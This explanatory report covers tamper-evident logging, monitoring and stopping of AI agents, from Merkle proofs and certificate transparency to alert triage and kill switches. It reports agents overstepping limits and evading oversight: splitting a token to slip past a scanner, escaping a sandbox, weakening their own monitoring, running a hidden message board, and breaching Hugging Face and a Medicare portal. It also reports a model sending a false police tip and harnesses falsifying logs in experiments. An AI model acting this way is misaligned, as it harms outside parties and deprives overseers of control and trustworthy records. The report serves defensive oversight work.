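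| Second | H1–2, H3–4, H5–6, H7–8 |
| Bottom | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |

Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. An auditor who has the root can therefore check a single entry without seeing the others. This is called an inclusion proof. For Omar's approval in entry 5, the company sends the auditor the entry and three hashes: H6, H7–8 and H1–4. The auditor then

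1. hashes entry 5 to get H5,
2. combines H5 with H6 to get H5–6,
3. combines H5–6 with H7–8 to get H5–8, and
4. combines H1–4 with H5–8 to get the root.

If the result matches the auditor's copy of the root, entry 5 is in the log exactly as the company sent it. To pass off a different entry, the company would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or just under one kilobyte.

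The auditor also needs to know that the company only adds to the log. At 15:00, the log had six entries, and the auditor kept a copy of its root, which combined H1–4 with H5–6. By 19:00, the log had eight entries. The company sends a consistency proof, which consists of the hashes H1–4, H5–6 and H7–8. The auditor combines H1–4 with H5–6 and checks that the result is the 15:00 root. The auditor then combines H5–6 with H7–8 to get H5–8, combines that with H1–4, and checks that the result is the 19:00 root. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both versions. If the manager had changed entry 5 after 15:00, H5–6 would be different, and no set of hashes would give both roots.

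According to Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the number of hashes in a consistency proof for *n* entries is at most log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one. For a billion entries, that is at most 31 hashes.

The manager could still have changed entry 5 without detection between Omar's approval at 14:09 and the auditor's copy at 15:00. But the billing program did not fail until 18:00, so nobody at the company had a reason to change the entry during those 51 minutes. Hourly copies protect well against people who want to hide a failure after they learn of it, but much less well against a component that falsifies its records from the start.

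Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, developed both kinds of proof for a log whose keeper is not trusted. In their design, auditors repeatedly challenge the logger to prove that entries are still there and that the log is consistent with earlier versions. Commercial products at the time relied on "write only" hardware and were secure only as long as it worked correctly. Crosby and Wallach measured more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second, which is fast enough for many agents at once.

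### Two histories of the same log

Log operators normally publish a signed tree head, which states the log's size and root and carries the operator's signature. The signature proves who issued the tree head, but not that everyone received the same one. A dishonest company could show its insurer a tree in which Omar wrote "old and unused" and show a court another in which he wrote "checked with billing". Each tree would produce valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so the insurer and the court would notice the difference only if they compared roots.

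Independent parties called witnesses make this comparison routinely. Each witness remembers the last tree head it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and adds its own signature only if the proof is valid. Witnesses see hashes rather than log entries, so the company doesn't have to show them its records.

The number of witness signatures that readers require affects whether an operator can get two conflicting histories accepted. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers accept any tree head signed by three of the witnesses. Two conflicting histories would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If two signatures were enough, the operator could show one history to two honest witnesses and the other to two more, and all four would sign in good faith.

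A company can also publish its roots where everyone sees the same copy, such as on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten forked histories. Their verifier detected none of them from the log alone, but all ten when the roots were on a blockchain. They estimated that publishing one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, compared with about $6,900 on Ethereum itself. At one event a second, the company could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log. They concede that a witnessed log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties can agree in advance on whom to trust, which a company and its auditor usually can.

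### How the web does it

The largest system of this kind protects web certificates. When a browser opens a bank's website, it relies on a company called a certificate authority to vouch that the site's cryptographic key belongs to the bank. A mistaken or hacked authority can vouch for an impostor. The Wikipedia article *Certificate Transparency* dates the remedy, public logs of all certificates, to 2011, after attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and malicious certificates appeared. Google engineers proposed the logs, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published the design as RFC 6962.

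An authority submits a certificate to a log and receives a signed timestamp, the log operator's promise to add the certificate soon. Browsers can refuse certificates without such timestamps, so authorities have a strong reason to use the logs. Website owners search the logs for certificates they did not ask for. If a log operator issues a timestamp but can't later provide an inclusion proof, the timestamp is evidence that the operator broke its promise.

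The logs have exposed some bad certificates, though they don't prevent them from being issued. In September 2015, Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it as a test, and further searches of the logs turned up more unauthorised certificates. After other failures came to light, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

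The second version of the design, RFC 9162, contains the proofs described above but remains experimental. In it, Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can show different histories to different readers, and that browsers must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Chrome partly compensates by monitoring the logs itself. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a program that checks whether certificates were included, whether versions of each log are consistent and whether the log is available. Engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

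Operators are replacing RFC 6962 logs with Static CT logs instead of moving to RFC 9162. The certificate authority Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its old logs in February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*) and now runs only static ones. Chrome gives static logs at most one minute to add a new entry, according to *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*. DigiCert (2026) reports that Chrome's policy also requires authorities to log all public certificates by 15 June 2026. But the security newsletter Feisty Duck notes that most of the world's certificates are in logs run by only five organisations, and that failures sometimes force operators to retire a log.

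The next version, the Merkle Tree Certificate, will merge the certificate with its log entry. It contains its own inclusion proof, so a site can't present a certificate that is missing from the log. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* that Apple will require three cosignatures on each certificate, which makes witnessing mandatory. In February 2026, Google planned to have these certificates in production by the end of 2027, but it now wants certificate authorities to offer them very early in 2027.

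This is urgent because future attackers may be able to forge today's signatures. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys, a common type. Logs of autonomous systems have the same problem if companies must keep them for years. Once attackers can forge a type of signature, an old tree head signed that way no longer proves who issued it. Before that happens, operators can ask witnesses to sign the old roots again with a newer method.

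### Signed records of what agents do

The IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2026) extends the idea beyond certificates to signed statements about products in a supply chain, such as a supplier's statement that a software package passed its tests. The supplier registers the statement with a transparency service, which adds it to a log that others can verify. But Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, found no draft from the SCITT working group that applied this approach to the actions of AI agents.

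Researchers have proposed many such systems themselves, and the costs they report are small.

| Proposal | Who writes the record | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Software run by the agent's operator | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log |
| *Notarized Agents* | The service that the agent calls | 0.45 milliseconds and 467 bytes per call |

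Both measurements leave out the time it takes to send anything to a public log or blockchain, but the sending can happen in the background. The time that logging adds is negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to choose an action, so delay is a poor reason for an agent's operator not to keep a tamper-evident log.

The proposals differ in whom they protect against. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) has the software that runs the agent sign a receipt for every tool call. If the model reports five search results when the receipt records three, or mentions a search that never took place, the mismatch is easy to find. This catches a model that misreports its work, but the software holds the signing key, so it could issue false receipts.

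*Mandato* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions against signed mandates, links its decisions in a hash chain, and timestamps Merkle roots over batches of them. The paper claims that an auditor can verify the log's integrity and completeness without trusting the operator. The hashes let an auditor verify integrity but not completeness, because an action that never reached the recorder doesn't change any hash.

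### False and missing entries

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent's harness a hash chain over its own log and made it write false records while it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

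Gaps also occur without bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool for coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects them all and prompts it to send one, but records neither the model's reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that the records of 19 of 28 runs looked complete but were missing tool calls, either for this reason or because a call had an invalid argument.

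Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one small change in each of 115 records and asked people and AI models whether each record had been altered. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. One model flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the clean ones, and the other two flagged 49%.

A tamper-evident log also needs someone to check it. If no auditor keeps the 15:00 root or asks for a consistency proof, the manager can rewrite entry 5 with as little risk of detection as in an ordinary database. Certificate logs have readers with a reason to check them. A bank, for example, wants to know if someone else holds a certificate in its name. A company's agent log may have no such reader until there is a lawsuit.

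### Letting someone else write the record

A second record, kept independently of the first, can expose both false and missing entries. Dai and colleagues placed one program between the harness and the model, and used another to record every process the agent started and every file it changed. The harness could not write to the resulting ledger. Comparing this ledger with the harness's own log exposed all 28 falsified runs.

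In a stricter test, with every rule fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found real gaps in 15 of them. The method can't detect some changes, such as a change to the last tool output of a run, because the harness never sends that output back to the model. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so longer ones might cause problems that the tests did not reveal.

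None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps such a second record, and in all of them only the harness writes to the log. A component should never control its own recorder. This matters in practice, since ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine tasks.

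A second record is often easiest to keep at a gateway that every action of a certain kind has to pass through. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's log is signed and chained, and it passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the firm's mail gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. To find out which, the firm also needs the gateway to record which program sent each message.

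Sequence numbers let an auditor detect missing entries without a full second copy of the log. If a database numbers every command it receives and returns the number to the harness to be logged, a log that skips from 871 to 873 is missing command 872. The database must assign the numbers, because a harness that numbers its own entries can omit a command and still produce an unbroken sequence. The auditor can detect commands missing from the end of the log only by also checking the latest number in the database.

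Approvals need the same separation. If the harness writes "Omar approves" into the log, it could also do so when Omar hasn't approved anything. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation for one email, but the firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, had no approval for it. The firm's policy required an approval on that server naming the recipient and the exact attachment, so the email broke the policy. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly recommend that a reviewer's approval carry a signature tied to the specific action. Neither method can show whether the reviewer understood what they were approving.

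When an agent deals with another company, that company can keep the evidence. In Figuera's design, the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt with its key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a witnessed log. A dishonest operator can't forge the receipt without the service's key. But an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and a service could collude with the operator. The log's search function might also return only ten of twenty receipts, and each of the ten would still pass its inclusion proof. The owner would have to download the whole log or search several logs to be more certain.

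By Figuera's own account, no service had adopted the design by mid-2026, since services gain little from issuing receipts. Companies can often use existing records instead. Dai and colleagues asked one model provider for its stored copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched their ledger exactly. Banks and email providers also keep records that an agent's operator can't edit, but an investigator has to request them before these companies delete them.

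## How is a log watched when nobody can read all of it?

If a company's software agents take a million actions a day and each log entry takes ten seconds to read, reading every entry would take about 2,800 hours a day. That would require about 350 people working eight-hour shifts. Programs therefore have to read most of the log, and people see only a small part of it.

### How an entry reaches a person

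Usually, fixed rules and AI monitors check every entry. A rule might raise an alert whenever a program opens a file of passwords or sends data to an address it has never used. Rules catch only what someone thought to list, but an AI monitor can also judge whether an action fits the user's task.

Software then ranks the alerts, ideally by both the likelihood and the size of the possible damage. A 2% chance that an agent has destroyed data worth $100,000 is an expected loss of $2,000, so it should rank far above a 60% chance that an agent has wasted $50. Reviewers read from the top of the list until their time runs out. They also read a random sample of the entries that raised no alert, since they would otherwise rarely learn what the monitors miss.

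Engineers use the reviewers' findings to change the alert rules. If a nightly backup job sets off 300 false alerts, engineers can write an exception for it. The exception should name that job and its exact command, since a general exception for backups would also hide an agent that copies customer data to the wrong place. If reviewers find a harmful action that raised no alert, engineers can write a new rule and run it over the old log to look for earlier cases.

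Monitors that check one entry at a time miss some kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its command because it contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The agent then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in the text the scanner checked. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the entire run and assesses where the agent's actions are leading.

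*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to examine users' responses for signs of faults that nobody has thought to look for. A complaint can reveal a mistake that no rule covers. This works less well for an agent that runs overnight, because no user is there to object.

### Nine real alerts among a thousand

Suppose that ten of the million daily actions are harmful, and that a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and only 0.1% of harmless ones. It catches nine of the ten, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless actions, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is for a harmful action.

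The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* is the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of harmless actions it flags. When *p* is very small, false alerts outnumber real ones unless *f* is very small too. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

Making the monitor more sensitive hardly helps. A perfect catch rate would add one real alert a day and would still leave 1,000 false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 900 of those false alerts, and about 8% of the remaining alerts would be real.

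If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, the original 1,009 alerts take 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. They would see more than a hundred false alarms for every real one, so they would probably start dismissing alerts by habit, as tired reviewers do with approval prompts.

### Adding a second stage

Now suppose a slower, more expensive model re-examines each alert, along with the user's request and the rest of the task. It forwards 90% of the harmful actions it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. The table also includes a more sensitive first monitor, which catches 99% of harmful actions but flags 1% of harmless ones.

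| Arrangement | Harmful actions that reach people | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| First monitor, then second model | 8.1 of 10 | 20 | 29% |
| More sensitive first monitor, then second model | 8.9 of 10 | 200 | 4% |

With the second model, one person can investigate the day's 28 alerts in less than five hours, but nearly one more harmful action a day goes undetected. The more sensitive monitor catches most of these additional actions, but the company then needs more than four people to read the alerts.

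The second model adds little cost because it checks only the 1,009 alerts. If it costs 100 times as much per action as the first monitor, this adds about 10% to the bill. Running it on every action would cost 100 times as much as the first monitor does.

The 2% in this example may be too low. The only harmless actions the second model receives are those the first model flagged as harmful, and these are harder to judge than ordinary ones. Engineers have to measure the second model's false alarm rate on these flagged actions.

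Each stage also misses some harmful actions. If people recognise 80% of those that reach them, the basic two-stage system catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. A company that reports only its first monitor's 90% overstates how much the whole system catches.

AI companies already use this design against misuse of their models. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind first run probes, which need little compute, and then send suspicious cases to a language model. A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Google DeepMind uses its version to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method the company tested. Neither company's paper covers a model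 that misbehaves on its own and might learn to evade the probes.

### What a random sample can find

If a fault is present in a share *p* of cases, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains at least one instance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 1% of cases, a reviewer who samples 299 has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a fault that occurs in 0.1% of cases, the same chance requires a sample of 2,995.

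| How common the fault is | Cases needed for a 95% chance | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 5,000 hours |

Sampling works well for common faults. If an agent gets the date wrong in 1% of its reports, a reviewer who reads 300 reports on the first day will probably find the fault. Each wrong date does little harm, and correcting the agent prevents all the later ones.

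The last row of the table is the rate of harmful actions in the example above. A reviewer who reads 300 random entries a day would find a harmful action about once every 333 days, by which time the agents would have taken more than 3,000. A disaster that happens only once is even harder to find, because a sample of 300 entries from a million has a 0.03% chance of including it. Even if the sample did include it, the reviewer would read the entry after the damage was done.

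The figures hold only if the cases are independent, and entries from the same task are not independent. If 300 entries come from only three tasks, they reveal little about the thousands of other tasks that day. Reviewers should therefore sample whole tasks, even though each takes longer to read.

Reviewers can also look where harm is most likely. Suppose all ten harmful actions are among the 10,000 a day that change systems the business runs on. The rate in that group is one in 1,000, so reviewers need to read about 3,000 entries instead of 300,000. OpenAI's LASER method applies a similar idea to conversations, using simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick out the most useful cases for safety evaluation. But a classifier may miss kinds of fault that nobody foresaw, so part of the sample should stay random.

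Harmful actions can be so rare that a sample small enough for people to review contains too few to measure how many a monitor misses. Engineers can instead plant artificial attacks in the log and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 90 of 100, its true catch rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. The result is weak evidence of how well it catches other kinds.

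Planted attacks also help engineers notice when a monitor has stopped working. A crashed monitor raises no alerts, so on a quiet day it looks the same as a working one. If engineers plant one harmless test every hour and no alert follows, they know within the hour that something is broken.

### How OpenAI watches its own agents

OpenAI reported in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) that an AI monitor was reading 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most capable models at the time. It received everything an agent had seen and done, including the agent's written reasoning. The system sent more serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

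The monitor found agents that had disguised commands to get past monitoring, started other copies of the model to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not detected deliberate sabotage. It also reported that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported on their own, plus others they had not. Catching the cases employees reported is a fairly easy test, since employees tend to notice the obvious ones.

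The missing 0.1% came mostly from unusual or local setups. In a system with a million actions a day, 0.1% is 1,000 actions, a hundred times the number of harmful actions in the example. The gap matters even more if an agent can move its work to those setups.

OpenAI's July account of its long-running model describes a worse failure. During internal use, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post results on the public site GitHub, although its user had told it to post them only to Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI paused access to the model and built the monitor that follows whole runs. It can pause a session and alert the user, who examines the run and decides whether to let it continue. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less.

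OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI rated all the misses low severity. In one of them, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it ran. A severity rating based on the outcome makes that miss look less serious than it was. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the model but objected that it did not explain why the earlier system had caught the problem only afterwards. He also asked how the new system would catch behaviour that nobody had anticipated, which rerunning old incidents can't show.

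*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman's (2026) report for the evaluation group METR, found gaps in what OpenAI's monitoring covered up to 21 July 2026. Any coverage figure depends on what the company counts. The 99.9% figure from March referred to coding traffic, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

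Monitoring more of a log costs more money. In August, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring takes about 20% more computing, as reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This expense gives a company good reason to run cheap checks first.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from October, describes a system built in this way.

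| Layer | What does the checking |
|---|---|
| 0 | Probes that read the agent's internal activity |
| 1 | An AI model that reviews the case |
| 2 | An AI agent that investigates |
| 3 | A further automated investigation |
| Last | People who respond |

According to *Rogue AI agents and the call for white-box monitoring*, the probes check the agent's internal activity at every token (each word or part of a word the model produces). OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat the system.

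The October account also discusses how to monitor agents without encouraging them to hide what they do. An agent trained to avoid whatever its monitor flags may learn to behave better, or it may learn to write reasoning that raises no alert. Alerts fall either way, so developers who use a monitor's findings in training need a separate way to check the agent's behaviour.

### In time, or afterwards

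An alert can prevent harm only if a person or program acts on it before the harm is complete. The delay includes the time it takes for the entry to reach the monitor, for the monitor to check it, for the alert to wait in the queue, and for a person to understand it. OpenAI's 30-minute figure in March covered the time until a serious case was sent to a person, so it excluded that person's review time.

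Whether an alert after 30 minutes is fast enough depends on the action. If an agent copies customer records to an outside address at a steady rate for six hours, stopping it after 30 minutes prevents eleven-twelfths of the loss. If it permanently deletes a folder in one second, the alert only helps people find out what happened. Fast and irreversible actions need a guard that can block them beforehand.

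In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had weeks to notice that something was wrong. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Artifactory is the service the agents were allowed to install software from.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in Artifactory |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
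| 5 July | Security staff begin responding after heavy use by agents knocks out Artifactory |
| 8 July | Agents rebuild their message board and regain internet access |
| 10–12 July | Agents find working Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials leads OpenAI to investigate |
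| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

The alert came nine days after the agents found the credentials, too late to protect Hugging Face. It did lead OpenAI to stop the evaluation while agents were gaining control of one of its own research clusters.

People had already seen the warning signs in May, so a better monitor would not have solved the whole problem. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Their staff accidentally erased the board when they rebuilt Artifactory, and the agents soon made another. A finding has to reach the people who can act on it, and someone has to check whether a new incident resembles an old one.

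The agents' written reasoning also contained clear evidence. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized" but continued anyway. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had already concluded that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Written reasoning may leave out what drove a decision, but in this case a monitor only needed to notice the agent's remark about authorization.

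OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that the company had turned off some safeguards for the evaluation to measure what the models could do. It adds that the safeguards in OpenAI's products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but the company made this judgement after it knew what to look for. A monitor that only raises alerts need not change what the agents can do, so it can stay on during such a test even when other safeguards are off.

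### When the people affected find out

Detecting a problem afterwards still matters, because people can repair some damage, look for similar cases and warn those affected. Long delays make all of this harder.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported that the model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

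An AI monitor might have trouble with this case because filling in forms is an ordinary part of web tasks. A simpler option would be a fixed rule that alerts on every form the model submits to a police or government site, since a test that picks web pages at random has no good reason to send anything to the police. Reviewers could read those few alerts the same day.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported other unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company considered the impact of these actions minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

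An agent run by OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

At least two months passed between the Medicare breach and its disclosure. Such an interval includes the time a company takes to detect an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. Better monitoring shortens the first part, while the second depends on who in the company decides to disclose, and how quickly. A company should record the two times separately, because detecting a breach within an hour does little for the portal's owner if the company then waits months to report it.

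The people affected may also be the first to notice a problem. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion three days before OpenAI's alert, but nobody connected the two until OpenAI investigated. In Philadelphia, the tip was filtered out as spam, which limited the harm but also gave the police little reason to ask who had sent it.

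## How is a fast system stopped, and its errors undone?

A system that has started to do harm goes on doing it until someone notices, decides what to do and makes it stop. The number of harmful actions in the meantime is

harmful actions = rate of action × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

The total loss is the number of actions the system takes before it stops, multiplied by the average harm per action. Suppose an agent sends ten wrong invoices a minute. A monitor takes 5 minutes to raise an alert, an engineer takes 20 minutes to decide what to do, and the harness takes 1 minute to halt the agent. By then, customers have received 260 wrong invoices. An instant stop button would have prevented only 10 of these, while halving the time to decide would have prevented 100.

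### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges (SEC, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, 2013).

Knight was updating the router for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already obtained. Power Peg could then no longer detect when an order was complete, but Knight never retested it. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power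 Peg on.

When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending new orders. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, though it may not have grown evenly.

Knight had two chances to detect the fault early. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these had built up at an even pace, they would have passed the limit in about one second.

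People saw the problem at the opening, so they seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router kept trading, even though they did not need to know the cause to disconnect it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Staff made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which is normally a sensible rollback. This restored the old code but left the flag on incoming orders. Under the old code, the flag switched on Power Peg, so those servers began to malfunction too.

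Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data to quote real prices. It fixed that system without considering whether others could send erroneous orders. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges over the 2012 failure, according to the SEC (2013).

### Pause, restrict, revoke, shut down

An operator can stop an agent in several ways, from mild to drastic.

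| Measure | What it does | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The harness gives the agent no new steps and saves its state | Commands already running and messages already queued |
| Narrower permissions | The agent keeps working but can, for example, only read | Harm through the permissions it still has |
| Revoked credentials | Outside services refuse the agent's passwords and keys | Sessions already open, and keys nobody knew it had |
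| Shutdown | The operator ends the agent's program | Programs it started elsewhere, scheduled jobs and orders already placed |

A pause is easy to lift, so a company can let any engineer order one on weak evidence, which makes the decision faster. A shutdown may destroy unfinished work and information that investigators need, so it requires a better reason.

Narrower permissions work only if the system can already tell the relevant users or tasks apart. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

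Revoking an agent's key may not stop it immediately. Many services check the key once and then issue a temporary pass. If the pass lasts an hour and the service doesn't check the key again, an agent that takes ten actions a minute could take up to 600 more after the operator revokes its key. Shorter passes reduce this number, but the agent has to renew them more often.

Perez argues that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere, because many actors share control of it. For example, Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 intrusion on its own servers, but OpenAI still had to halt the agents. To stop a large group of agents, an operator needs a current list of every agent, the agents each one started, their keys and their scheduled jobs. The operator also needs a contact at each outside service.

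Expiring permissions can replace part of that list. If each agent's permission to act expires after a minute unless the harness renews it, the operator can stop the whole group by ending renewals, even if some agents are unreachable. However, a network failure also stops healthy agents, and the method depends on outside services respecting the expiry.

Someone still has to decide to stop the system. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where an escalator caught a man's clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The button worked and anyone could use it, so almost all the delay was in deciding to press it.

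Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 kept in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases involving agents or physical harm mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, while other cases mostly lacked someone with the legal authority to do it. The 80% may be too high for AI failures in general, because people are less likely to report an incident that someone stopped early.

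### Where can a system safely stop?

Stopping an autonomous system can itself do harm. An automated car that switched off in the fast lane would endanger everyone behind it. Engineers instead design the car to reach a minimal risk condition, which the Society of Automotive Engineers defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The best condition depends on what still works. A car with a failed sensor may be able to reach the hard shoulder, while one with failing steering may have to stop in its lane.

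A manoeuvre that is usually safe can be wrong in a particular case. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She would have been safer if it had stayed where it was. But robotaxis that stay stopped can block streets, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut.

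| System | A possible safe state | What an abrupt stop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a motorway | Stationary on the hard shoulder | Leave the car standing in fast traffic |
| Airliner | Stable flight with the pilots in control, followed by a landing | Take away control that the aircraft needs to stay in the air |
| Trading program | No open orders, and positions the firm can afford to hold | Leave the firm with large positions that may lose value |
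| Change to a database | The complete old version or the complete new one | Leave some records in each version |

An aircraft in flight can stay in a safe state only while it has fuel. A small drone can hover while its operator decides what to do, but it also needs a rule for when the battery runs low.

When Knight's router stopped, the firm owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74 companies, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it still had to buy. Any price movement could still add to the loss, and closing every position at once would have moved prices against the firm. A trading halt gives a firm time to think but does not remove its positions, so its plan for stopping has to cover those positions as well as the orders it is sending.

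Transactions are the usual protection against half-finished database changes. A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all, so if the program stops partway through, the database keeps the old version. But a transaction can't undo actions outside the database, such as emails the program has already sent to customers about the change.

### Which actions can people undo?

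An action is reversible if people can restore exactly what was there before, compensable if a further action can make up for it at an acceptable cost, and irreversible if neither is possible. Restoring a private file from a copy reverses an edit. Cancelling a hotel room for a $50 fee compensates for booking it. Sending customers' medical records to a stranger is irreversible.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider must have seen the change, received it or acted on it. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

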